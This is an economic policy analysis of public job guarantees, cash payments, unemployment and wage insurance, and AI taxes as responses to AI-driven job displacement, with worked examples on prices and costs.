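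Programme wages would be only one cause of higher rents. If rich households receive most of the gains from AI, they will bid for land whether or not there is a job guarantee. Programme wages would raise rents little in towns with empty houses. In cities with few vacancies, programme workers would bid against each other for the same flats, and landlords would collect part of the programme's wage bill. If the government then raised the wage to keep up with rents, landlords could collect part of the increase too.

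Energy is easier to expand than land, but power stations take years to build. Dynan and colleagues point out that continued investment in computing and energy could also raise interest rates, which would make mortgages and new buildings more expensive.

Tcherneva accepts that a stable programme wage will not make rent, health care or utility bills affordable. She wants public employees to provide more of these essentials directly, including new public housing. Wray and colleagues would let programme workers insulate homes in poor neighbourhoods, which would reduce energy bills, but would keep them off most large construction projects. American law often requires contractors on public works to pay more than $15 an hour, and Wray and colleagues did not want the programme to undercut those contractors. Under their design, programme workers would have more money to spend on rent but would add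 very little to the supply of housing.

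## What work would there be, and what would it be worth?

A job guarantee that hires ten million people needs useful work for all of them, and insulating homes would employ only a small share. The value of what these workers produce affects prices as well as public support.

### How many jobs could there be?

Supporters often suggest elder care first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, 4.3 million Americans worked in 2024 as aides who help older or disabled people wash, dress and eat. The bureau expects 765,800 openings a year until 2034, roughly nine in ten of them because somebody leaves. It expects the number of jobs to grow by only about 74,000 a year.

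Low pay is one reason people leave care work. *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), by the non-profit PHI, found that in every state these workers' median pay was below that of jobs with similar or lower entry requirements. Programme workers could fill some of the openings, but ordinary employers could also attract workers to them by paying more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 2.2 million more private jobs in health care and social assistance by 2035, and 411,000 more in construction. *Here are the top-growing jobs in the country* (Peck and Davis, 2026) reported that home health care aides account for 847,300 of the new jobs, the most of any occupation. Together, these sectors would add 2.6 million jobs, enough for about a quarter of the ten million people displaced in Dynan and colleagues' permanent scenario. Employers would fill many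 of those jobs without a guarantee.

These forecasts count only the care somebody will pay for, and people may need much more. About 3.2 million home care workers look after 7.3 million people, so doubling the number of workers per client would take another 3.2 million. The need will also grow. PHI reports that the United States has 31 working-age adults for each person aged 85 or over and will have only 12 by 2060.

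Unmet need for child care is harder to count because parents who can't find or afford a place often stay at home, and their need doesn't appear in job vacancy figures. Tcherneva describes child care as chronically short of staff but doesn't estimate how many more workers it needs. The median child care worker earns $32,050 a year, or about $15.40 an hour for full-time work, so a $25 programme wage would attract many people who already do this work.

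A construction trade association estimated that the industry needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. The association's estimates for 2023 and 2024 were above half a million. It represents employers, who benefit when more people enter the trade.

Estimates for environmental repair are the vaguest. Tcherneva proposes flood control, fire prevention and the clean-up of damaged land, but doesn't say how many people each would employ. The Civilian Conservation Corps showed that a government can put large numbers of untrained people to work outdoors. But the most valuable sites come first, so each further project is probably worth less.

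Finding useful work for three million people therefore looks realistic. Ten million would require a large expansion of public services. If the 15 million participants the Levy team projected joined as well, the programme would employ more people than all state and local governments do today.

### Supervisors, training and materials

The home care workforce grew by 1.8 million in the ten years to 2024, or about 180,000 a year. If AI permanently displaced ten million people over thirty years, the average would be 333,000 a year, which would give a government time to create posts in several fields. It would not have that time if a recession displaced several million people at once. Argentina's programme grew much faster than the home care workforce, but mostly through simple community projects.

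Aides usually need only a high-school diploma and short training, although agencies that receive federal money must also test them. Supervision would limit hiring more than training would, because home health aides generally work under nurses. If one nurse could oversee 20 aides, a million new aides would require 50,000 nurses. Nurses earn a median of $93,600, and hospitals already compete for them, so the programme could push up their pay. Companionship, cooking and cleaning need less medical supervision.

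Construction requires skilled labour and expensive materials and machinery. Construction in Focus' *U.S. demand for construction talent continues to grow* notes that training takes years and that a fifth of the workforce is over 55. The trade association's model, described in Contractor Supply Magazine's *ABC* (2025), assumes about 3,550 construction jobs for each additional $1 billion of spending, or $282,000 a job. A programme job at $25 an hour costs about $75,400 with the Levy plan's allowance for benefits and materials, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 13,300 jobs. This comparison leaves out jobs at the firms that supply builders. Even so, a programme that built houses would spend far more on timber, cement and equipment than the Levy plan allows.

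### Useful work and prices

Wages paid for useless work add to spending without adding anything to buy. Useful work can offset this, though it doesn't always do so.

Suppose 90 workers each earn 1 and together buy 84 units of shop goods and 6 units of paid care, at a price of 1 each. Each worker produces one unit, and firms cannot produce more. The government then hires 10 other people at 0.6 each. They spend all their pay, so total spending rises from 90 to 96.

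| What the ten programme workers do | Price of shop goods | Cost of everything households bought before |
|---|---|---|
| Dig holes and fill them in | 1.067 | 96 |
| Visit lonely people free of charge | 1.067 | 96 |
| Make 6 more units of goods, which the government sells | 1.00 | 90 |
| Provide the 6 units of care free, while the private carers move to making goods | 1.067 | 89.6 |

The visits may be worth more to people than anything else in the table, but they affect prices exactly as the holes do, because both leave people with the same amount of money to spend and add nothing to the goods on sale. Free care also leaves shop prices 6.7 percent higher, but households pay slightly less than before for everything they used to buy, provided the private carers find other work. If the carers join the programme instead, the same purchases cost 93.6, or 4 percent more than at the start.

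Free child care could let parents take jobs, but they would spend their pay too. If five parents each produced one more unit and earned 1, the price would fall only from 1.067 to 1.063. A parent who returned to nursing would help more by easing a specific shortage. How useful the work is matters less for prices when private firms have idle capacity.

Ohtake's model tracks only the prices of private goods, so it omits free public services. In the earlier example, the price would have stayed at 1.40 whether the 4.3 extra public workers taught children or dug holes. The model therefore leaves out much of the benefit of hiring people and the main way hiring them could be a waste.

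Paying all 4.3 million care aides $52,000 a year (the full-time equivalent of $25 an hour) instead of the current median of $34,900 would cost up to $74 billion a year. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for 68 percent of care at home and in the community, so much of the cost would appear in public budgets rather than in consumer prices.

### Would a permanent programme become make-work?

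A job guarantee must find a place for everyone who applies, and unlike a firm, it does not lose customers when it makes something nobody wants. Managers who run out of useful tasks are likely to invent useless ones, and neither they nor their workers have much reason to complain. This matters more if people stay for thirty years than if they stay for six months.

AI makes the objection stronger. Software that can replace a claims clerk at an insurance company can also replace one at a public benefits office. The government could keep AI out of the programme and pay people to do work that software could do faster, or it could use AI and run short of tasks. As AI improves, the programme would have to employ more people even as the number of public tasks that require human workers fell.

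Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, explain that unproductive work is wasteful even when it is well paid, because it uses up time the worker could have enjoyed. Suppose the programme pays $25 an hour for work that produces $5 of value, and the worker values an hour of free time at $10. If the government instead paid $18 and required no work, the worker would have income and free time worth $28. Taxpayers would save $7 and lose $5 of output, so both would gain. In their model, a society that grows rich through automation should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs.

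Tcherneva replies that there is plenty of useful work and too few people to do it. She writes that Minsky wanted jobs to be offered whether or not they were profitable, but still wanted them to be useful. She notes that the federal agency for truck safety has 350 investigators for about 500,000 companies, and that the Food and Drug Administration has 433 inspectors for more than 250,000 facilities. Both could use more staff, but a tenfold increase at both would create only about 7,000 jobs. Tcherneva also argues that past programmes failed where they did because they were poorly funded and ended too soon, not because the work was make-work, though she doesn't put a value on what they produced.

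Another reply is that people may prefer to receive some services from a human. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. These jobs can survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does the work at least as well, and have enough income to pay. A public programme would remove the last condition if taxpayers were willing to pay instead.

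Care for frail people is a good candidate because company is part of the service, and lifting somebody out of bed takes a capable robot as well as capable software. But Korinek and Juelfs don't measure how strongly people prefer human carers. Someone who would rather have a human might still choose a machine that comes immediately at three in the morning.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, proposes expanding public work with people and communities if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It argues that existing staff shortages are reason enough to do this, even for those who see no special value in having a job.

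### What is a job worth beyond the pay?

The clearest experiment on that value took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 Rohingya adults, few of whom had work, and randomly assigned them by neighbourhood block to three groups. One group received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for answering a short survey. Another earned the same amount, on average, by working three days a week. The control group received 50 taka.

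The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record what neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. After eight weeks, the workers' score on an index of well-being had risen by 0.21 units compared with the control group's. Cash alone raised the score by 0.06 units, too little to distinguish from no effect. The workers were also less depressed, reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

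The researchers then offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it unpaid, and more than half would keep working even if it meant giving up a 200-taka payment for an easier task.

Most of the advantage of work over cash appeared among men, who felt more valuable to their families when they worked and less valuable when they only received money. Women gained modestly from both work and cash. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that contact with neighbours or service to the community explained the benefit. Even make-work might therefore help, but the study did not test a job that people knew to be pointless, because the researchers had told the workers that their records would improve services in the camps.

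Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere. Their participants had fled mass violence, could not legally take formal jobs, and did light, part-time clerical work. Participants in the Austrian job guarantee also reported greater well-being, which makes it more likely that some of the benefit carries over to rich countries. Neither study tested the effects of working forty hours a week for many years.

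A job can be good for people without justifying a subsidy. Workers who know they will enjoy a job will accept lower pay for it, so Korinek and Juelfs would subsidise only the benefits that workers overlook and those that go to other people:

subsidy per hour = benefit to others + (benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

Benefits to others might include social ties and political stability. Either part can be negative, for example if commuters add to congestion or people overestimate how happy work makes them.

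The worker in the earlier example produces $5 an hour and gives up free time worth $10. Suppose each hour of work also gives the worker $6 of well-being, of which the worker expects only $2, and gives other people $3 of benefit. The hour of work is then worth 5 + 6 + 3 = $14, more than the free time. But at a wage of $5, the worker expects a benefit of only $7 and stays at home. The right subsidy is $7, which covers the $3 benefit to other people and the $4 of well-being the worker doesn't expect, and raises pay to $12. If the programme pays $25, the remaining $13 is income support, and this argument gives no reason to make it depend on work.

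The Bangladeshi results don't fit this case for subsidies well. The refugees' willingness to work unpaid suggests that they recognised the benefit of working, at least after eight weeks of experience. But the formula assumes that anyone who accepts a low enough wage can find a job. The refugees could not, and displaced workers might not either if demand is weak or the minimum wage exceeds what employers think their work is worth. A job guarantee would then offer something people want and cannot get elsewhere, which is a better argument for it than the claim that people don't recognise the benefit of working.

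Korinek and Juelfs also note that retirement tends to make people happier while unemployment makes them miserable, so the harm of not working depends partly on how society regards people without jobs. They would support jobs for those who want them during a transition, but expect that people will eventually find purpose and company in other ways.

### Would the jobs suit office workers?

A former office worker could train quickly as a care aide but might not want to stay. The pay would be lower, and aides often work evenings and weekends, risk back injuries and sometimes face violent behaviour from confused clients. Among home care workers, 85 percent are women and only 22 percent have a two-year college degree or more. Someone who spent years calming angry customers might be very good at the job, but a reluctant accountant might do it badly, and the client would suffer. A programme open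 to everyone therefore needs other work for people unsuited to looking after frail adults or small children.

Construction is a poor match for most older office workers because it is physically demanding and takes years to learn. Public administration is much closer to what they know. They could process benefit claims, inspect workplaces, advise school pupils or help run the job guarantee. If one post in ten involved planning, payroll or supervision, a programme with ten million posts would need a million people with those skills.

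This is also the kind of work AI is most likely to take over. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced categories for comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, which could help governments avoid retraining people for jobs that are about to disappear. Office workers may have better prospects in jobs that combine paperwork with in-person work, such as inspecting nursing homes or helping older people arrange care.

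## How do the job proposals for AI displacement compare with cash and insurance?

In 2026, American politicians responded to the prospect of AI displacement with bills for public jobs, cash payments, longer unemployment benefits and new taxes. None had become law by early December. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, is the closest to the New Deal. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs through a new agency, the Work Protection Administration.

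### Would the Casar bill hire people or buy from firms?

The argument that hiring raises prices less than government purchases do applies to this bill only if the money pays for employees and not for contracts. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the federal government would give grants to states, cities, tribes, non-profits, unions and educational institutions instead of hiring or buying directly. The recipients would use the money for work such as building housing, modernising infrastructure and improving child care and elder care. They must hire adults for at least 30 hours a week, in jobs whose main duties a person performs, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary of the bill.

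That is close to government employment. A city that employs child-care staff with its grant pays no mark-up on their labour. But PolicyRisk mentions no rule that recruits must be out of work, so the city could hire them away from a private nursery. Housing is a harder case because few cities have their own building crews. PolicyRisk mentions no limit on subcontracting either, and a city that hired a building firm would pay the firm's mark-up and let the firm choose the workers. The argument about prices therefore supports the bill's care jobs better than its construction jobs.

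H.R. 10044 would fund jobs through grants that organisations compete for. It is not a job guarantee, because tax revenue limits the number of jobs and nobody has a right to one. The bill sets no single wage, but pay must meet the applicable minimum, and the jobs must come with at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave and health insurance comparable to that of federal employees. The agency would also favour permanent jobs, so employment under the bill would not shrink in a boom as a buffer stock should. The claim that a job guarantee makes inflation steadier therefore doesn't apply to a programme like this.

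While unemployment is 5 percent or less, the tax would be 2 percent of the value of the tokens (the units of text that AI models work with) that a company processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. At the 3 percent rate, every $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for about 40,000 programme jobs that pay $25 an hour and cost $75,400 a year each. Employing 3 million displaced workers would require $7.5 trillion of AI revenue, nearly a quarter of American GDP. The programme would therefore stay small unless the tax rate rose steeply.

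The tax rate does rise with unemployment, but the programme could reduce its own funding by hiring people. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which counts unemployed people and those who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. People hired by the programme would no longer count, so the tax rate would fall. Suppose U-4 would reach 11 percent without the programme, and each point above 5 percent raises enough tax to employ 1 percent of the labour force. The programme would then settle at 3 percent of the labour force, with U-4 at 8 percent. If it hired more people, the tax would no longer cover their jobs.

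Casar (2026) earlier described a better rule in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*. He pointed to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephones for low-income households and adjusts its fee every quarter to raise the amount it needs. A tax rate based on both the number of people in the programme and the number still unemployed would avoid the problem.

### Proposals for a true guarantee

In September, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee. *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2026) describes an enforceable legal right to a federally funded, locally managed job for every adult who wants one. Such a resolution states a goal and creates no jobs. The announcement cites rising unemployment, not AI, as the reason for the proposal, although the rate was only a little over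 4 percent.

Pressley's office doesn't specify a wage, so nobody can estimate how much her guarantee would raise prices. The office says the guarantee would pressure low-wage employers to improve pay and benefits. In the simulations, that pressure was the main way a job guarantee raised prices.

The more cautious *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act* (2026) would pay for local job guarantees in places where unemployment is at least 150 percent of the national rate, which means at least 6 percent when the national rate is 4 percent. These places have the most idle labour, so hiring there should put the least pressure on wages. Such trials could show how local employers respond but, like the Austrian trial, would reveal little about national inflation.

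MMTUK's *A Counter-Inflationary Job Guarantee for the United Kingdom* (2026) proposes guaranteed jobs paying £15 an hour, or £31,200 a year. The programme would open in about 30 percent of local authorities and reach the whole country within four years. If it opened everywhere in a single year, the estimated net cost would be between £6.8 billion and £29.2 billion, depending on how many people joined.

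These figures imply between 720,000 and 2.4 million full-time places, each costing about £34,300 before savings. That is only 10 percent more than the wage, while the Levy plan added 25 percent for materials alone. Adding 25 percent here would raise the higher estimate from £29 billion to about £40 billion.

MMTUK expects a small, temporary effect on inflation. But a commission would review the wage every year against the cost of living, and regular increases would weaken the wage as an anchor for prices. In the scenario with more participants, their number falls by about half within four years as people return to private work, which would not happen if firms had given that work to AI.

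### Sperling's case for jobs over universal payments

Gene Sperling advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, founded a research group at Georgetown University to develop responses to AI job losses. He also helped Casar announce H.R. 10044. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that full employment should be the goal if AI destroys many jobs. He makes four objections to universal basic income and to "AI dividends", which would give every American an equal share of the gains from AI:

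- They undervalue the dignity, purpose and social contact that people get from work.
- They overlook how full employment helps workers win higher pay and a share of productivity gains.
- Their cost would probably crowd out spending on new jobs.
- They miss the chance to employ people in fields such as care.

His first objection has some experimental support, since refugees in Bangladesh gained more well-being from a job than from the same amount of cash. Sperling cites President Franklin Roosevelt, whose aides advised that cheques could cost much less than work programmes. Roosevelt chose the programmes anyway to preserve people's self-respect. That reason may justify spending more on jobs, but it doesn't show that they are the cheaper way to support displaced workers.

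The second objection makes it harder to argue that public hiring avoids inflation. Sperling wants full employment partly because it gives workers more bargaining power, and Sawyer worries about a job guarantee for the same reason. Higher pay doesn't have to raise prices if it comes out of profits, which is plausible when AI makes firms much more profitable. But supporters can't rely on both strong wage growth and wage restraint.

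The figures support Sperling's point about cost. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about 10 percent of GDP. If 3 million people had lost their jobs to AI, only about 1 percent of the money would go to them. The same sum would pay for about 43 million programme jobs at $25 an hour, far more than would be needed under any displacement forecast in this field.

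An AI dividend would be cheaper but could be very small. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or about $150 per American for every $1 trillion of shares it held.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues for paying people without requiring work. At any given time, most Americans have no job because they are children, retired, ill or caring for others, and governments already know how to support them. More productive technology makes that support easier to afford. The argument is persuasive about income, but it leaves Sperling's point about the value of work unanswered.

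### What AI companies propose

Companies that sell AI benefit if the public accepts displacement more easily, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny as any other industry's. They also have reason to prefer voluntary schemes to compulsory taxes.

Anthropic has proposed more public work if unemployment passes its historical peaks. In October, it announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public-benefit fund if shareholders approve. The Chinese news site ifeng's 凤凰AI研究院 (2026) reported that job losses are one of the fund's priorities, but that the company would own the fund outright. Anthropic would therefore keep more control than under Sanders's bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on AI revenue.

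Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved from supporting cash payments to the idea of giving people computing power. This would widen the use of AI, which helps his company, but people could use the computing power to pay rent only if they could sell it. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, promised each American child one SpaceX share, which would do little to replace a parent's lost salary.

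*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax, under which people below a certain income receive money instead of paying tax. For example, someone with no earnings might receive $12,000 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so the payment would end once they earned $24,000. That costs much less than paying everyone. The paper ranks the policies with an automated system of AI agents, which is weaker evidence than a trial or even a tested economic model. In a separate essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at the company, assess how well eleven policies would work in different scenarios and how feasible they are. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in support for workers that does not make AI more expensive to use.

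### One displaced worker under five policies

Suppose an office worker earning $1,400 a week loses their job to AI, and a nearby shop would pay them $680 a week. The table shows what the worker would receive under simple versions of five policies, and what else each policy would do. The price column assumes the government borrows the money and the economy has little slack.

| Policy | Who gets the money | Worker's weekly income | Labour available to private firms | Likely effect on prices | If few people are displaced |
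|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee at $15 an hour | Anyone who takes a public job | $600 | Falls if many private jobs pay less | One-time rise | It still attracts low-paid workers |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Every adult | $231, or $911 with the shop job | Falls somewhat | Large rise | The full cost remains |
| Longer unemployment benefits | People who qualify and have no job | $400 | Falls slightly while people search | Small rise | The cost is low |
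| Wage insurance covering half the loss | People who take a lower-paid job | $1,040 with the shop job | Rises | Little change | The cost is low |
| Wage subsidy of $200 a week | Employers | $680 or slightly more | Unchanged, but firms hire more | Little change | Firms collect money for hires they would have made anyway |

All five policies add to demand, but their effect on prices also depends on what the recipients do. Someone who takes the shop job helps supply the goods other people buy, while a programme worker does so only if the programme's services replace something people would otherwise pay for.

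In a deep slump, the differences in the price column would mostly disappear because firms could serve the extra customers with idle staff and equipment. Wage insurance would help few people then, because it pays only after a worker finds a private job.

### Longer unemployment benefits

The main insurance proposal in Congress is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October with three other Democrats. States now have considerable control over how long unemployment benefits last and how much they pay. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

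That threshold suits a recession better than gradual displacement. In the milder scenario from Dynan and colleagues, 3 million more Americans are out of work at any time. This would raise unemployment from 4.0 to about 5.8 percent, which is not enough to make the 52 weeks available nationally. The rate would also exclude people who stopped looking for work.

Wyden's bill includes separate support for people who lose their jobs to technological change. They could receive "transition wages" while they retrain. Blake cites two accounts of how long these could last, one saying up to 26 extra weeks and the other up to two years. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because an employer may replace a worker with AI, lose customers and move offices in the same year.

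A "jobseeker's allowance" would cover people who cannot claim ordinary unemployment benefits, such as gig workers. Under a similar 2025 bill, it would also cover people entering the labour force for the first time (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025). That matters for AI because firms have so far reduced their hiring of young workers more visibly than they have laid people off, and someone who never got a first job cannot claim ordinary benefits.

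Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes research showing that confusing rules and complicated applications deter eligible people from claiming unemployment benefits. The benefits therefore support demand less than they would if everyone eligible received them. A job guarantee could have the same weakness if applying were as difficult.

Benefits also give people a reason to wait before taking a job. In the example, taking the shop job means giving up $400, so a 40-hour week adds only $280 to the worker's income, or $7 an hour. Some people will search longer, and shops may have to offer higher pay to fill vacancies. But a longer search can lead to a better match, and it makes little difference to employment when there are few vacancies.

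Edwards (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by letting workers choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits. In the example, each public job would cost only $200 a week more than the benefit, plus supervision and materials. People would still have to qualify for benefits, which would limit how many low-paid workers left private firms. Edwards considers health insurance the largest obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States, since many Americans lose their cover with their job. Including health insurance would make a programme much more attractive than its wage alone would, and would draw more people out of private jobs that lack it.

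### Wage insurance and subsidies

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* recommends it because retraining alone may not restore the incomes of mid- or late-career workers. In the example, it pays $360 a week, while a programme job costs $870 a week, including the Levy plan's allowance for benefits and materials. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a related form of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

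Of the five policies, wage insurance is probably the least likely to raise prices when private jobs are available. It encourages former office workers to take vacant jobs in shops and warehouses, which restrains pay there and increases output. A job guarantee does the opposite if it pays as much as those employers or more. But wage insurance would expose people who already work in shops to more competition, and employers might offer less because they know the government will cover part of a new hire's lost pay.

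Wage subsidies go to employers. The *Jobs for Economic Recovery Act of 2020* would have covered wages, payroll taxes and supervision for placements in government, non-profits and ordinary firms. Subsidies reduce the cost of labour, so competing firms may charge less. The main drawback is that firms also claim them for people they would have hired anyway. If firms would have hired 60 of every 100 subsidised workers without the subsidy, each additional job costs two and a half times the subsidy per worker.

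To save a job at the call centre described earlier, a subsidy would have to exceed the $9 an hour that AI saves the firm, and it would have to grow as AI got cheaper. Subsidising jobs that AI cannot do would achieve more with the same money.

### The case against all of these programmes

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm (2026) oppose training programmes, unemployment aid, income supplements and guaranteed incomes. Solon and Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that a country gains from new technology when labour and capital move quickly from old uses to new ones. They also argue that earlier programmes did little for the workers they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else.

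The argument extends to public jobs, although it was not made about them. A person in a permanent public job with good benefits is less likely to join a growing private firm, so output is lower and prices are higher. This objection is stronger against H.R. 10044, which favours permanent jobs, than against a guarantee that pays a low fixed wage, because people leave those jobs as soon as a firm offers more.

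Solon and Gramm assume that new private jobs will replace the old ones. If they are right, wage insurance addresses their concern better than doing nothing, because people receive it only after they have taken a new job. But if displacement is permanent, keeping people out of public jobs does not free them for other work.

### If displacement proves small

Insurance has a clear advantage if AI eliminates few jobs, because the government pays only when somebody suffers a loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* adds that a better safety net helps people who lose a job for any reason. The government can therefore act without knowing how many jobs AI will eliminate.

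A job guarantee would also employ few displaced workers in that case, but it would still raise pay for the lowest-paid workers. Whether that is good depends on why a government adopted the guarantee. Pressley would welcome it, but a government that wanted only to protect people from AI would have changed the pay of millions of other workers for little reason.

H.R. 10044 would adjust only partly to the number of jobs lost to AI, because its revenue depends mainly on AI companies' sales. Supporters expect the adjustment to be automatic. In Casar's announcement, the computer scientist Serena Booth argued that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. However, companies could sell a great deal of AI that helps people work without replacing them. The tax rate would then stay low, but the government would still collect the tax and create permanent jobs in an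 economy already close to full employment.

### How the source of the money affects prices

How the government raises the money matters as much as whether it provides jobs or cash. In the earlier example, 90 private workers spent 90 on 90 units, and the government then hired ten people at 0.6 each. The table shows how different ways of funding their total pay of 6 affect prices if the ten provide free public services.

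| Source of the 6 | If firms can produce more | If firms cannot produce more |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Price 1.00, 96 units sold | Price 1.067, 90 units sold |
| Tax on wages | Price 1.00, 90 units sold | Price 1.00, 90 units sold |
| Tax on money that AI companies' owners would have saved | Price 1.00, 96 units sold | Price 1.067, 90 units sold |
| Tax on AI use, passed on to customers in full | Price 1.067, 90 units sold | Price 1.067, 90 units sold |

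The tax on wages prevents any rise in prices because private workers spend 6 less while programme workers spend 6 more. The tax on savings has the same effect on prices as borrowing, but it keeps the government out of debt.

The tax on AI use raises prices by 6.7 percent, even when firms have idle capacity and hiring alone would have left prices unchanged. Private workers end up with almost the same real income as under the tax on wages, which reduces their pay instead of raising prices and so doesn't appear in the inflation figures. The AI tax raises prices only once, unless the government keeps increasing it.

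If the government spent the 6 on cash or insurance benefits instead of wages, and the recipients spent it all, every number in the table would stay the same. Only the public services the country received would differ.

Casar wants AI providers to pay the tax, not their customers. But a law can determine only who sends the money to the government. In the standard textbook analysis of a small tax:

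share passed on to customers = s ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If s is 4 and d is 1, customers pay 80 percent of the tax. While chips and data centres are scarce, s is close to zero, so AI companies would bear most of the tax. Once they can add capacity easily, s is large and customers would pay nearly all of it. The tax would therefore be more likely to raise prices in later years, when displacement might also be greatest.

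At the bill's starting rates, the tax would barely affect prices. If AI services make up 5 percent of a firm's costs, a 3 percent tax raises its total costs by at most 0.15 percent. A tax large enough to employ 10 million people at $25 an hour would have to bring in about 2.3 percent of GDP, and it could raise the price level by roughly that much if AI companies and their customers passed on the full amount.

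The low rate would also do little to slow automation, another of Casar's aims. He points out that employers pay payroll taxes on wages but not on AI. An employer owes about $3,800 in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary. If AI can do the job for $20,000, a 3 percent tax adds only $600 to its cost. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, the tax needed to prevent excessive automation was slightly larger than the cost of the AI itself.

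Other proposals would tax different parts of the industry. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, and that Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots. Wyden would tax data-centre operators and remove some of their tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

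A tax on data centres might even reduce inflation at first. If companies built fewer of them, they would need fewer electricians and less electricity, both of which the AI boom has made scarcer. Later, the smaller supply of computing power would make AI services more expensive than without the tax, and the prices of other goods would fall less than expected.
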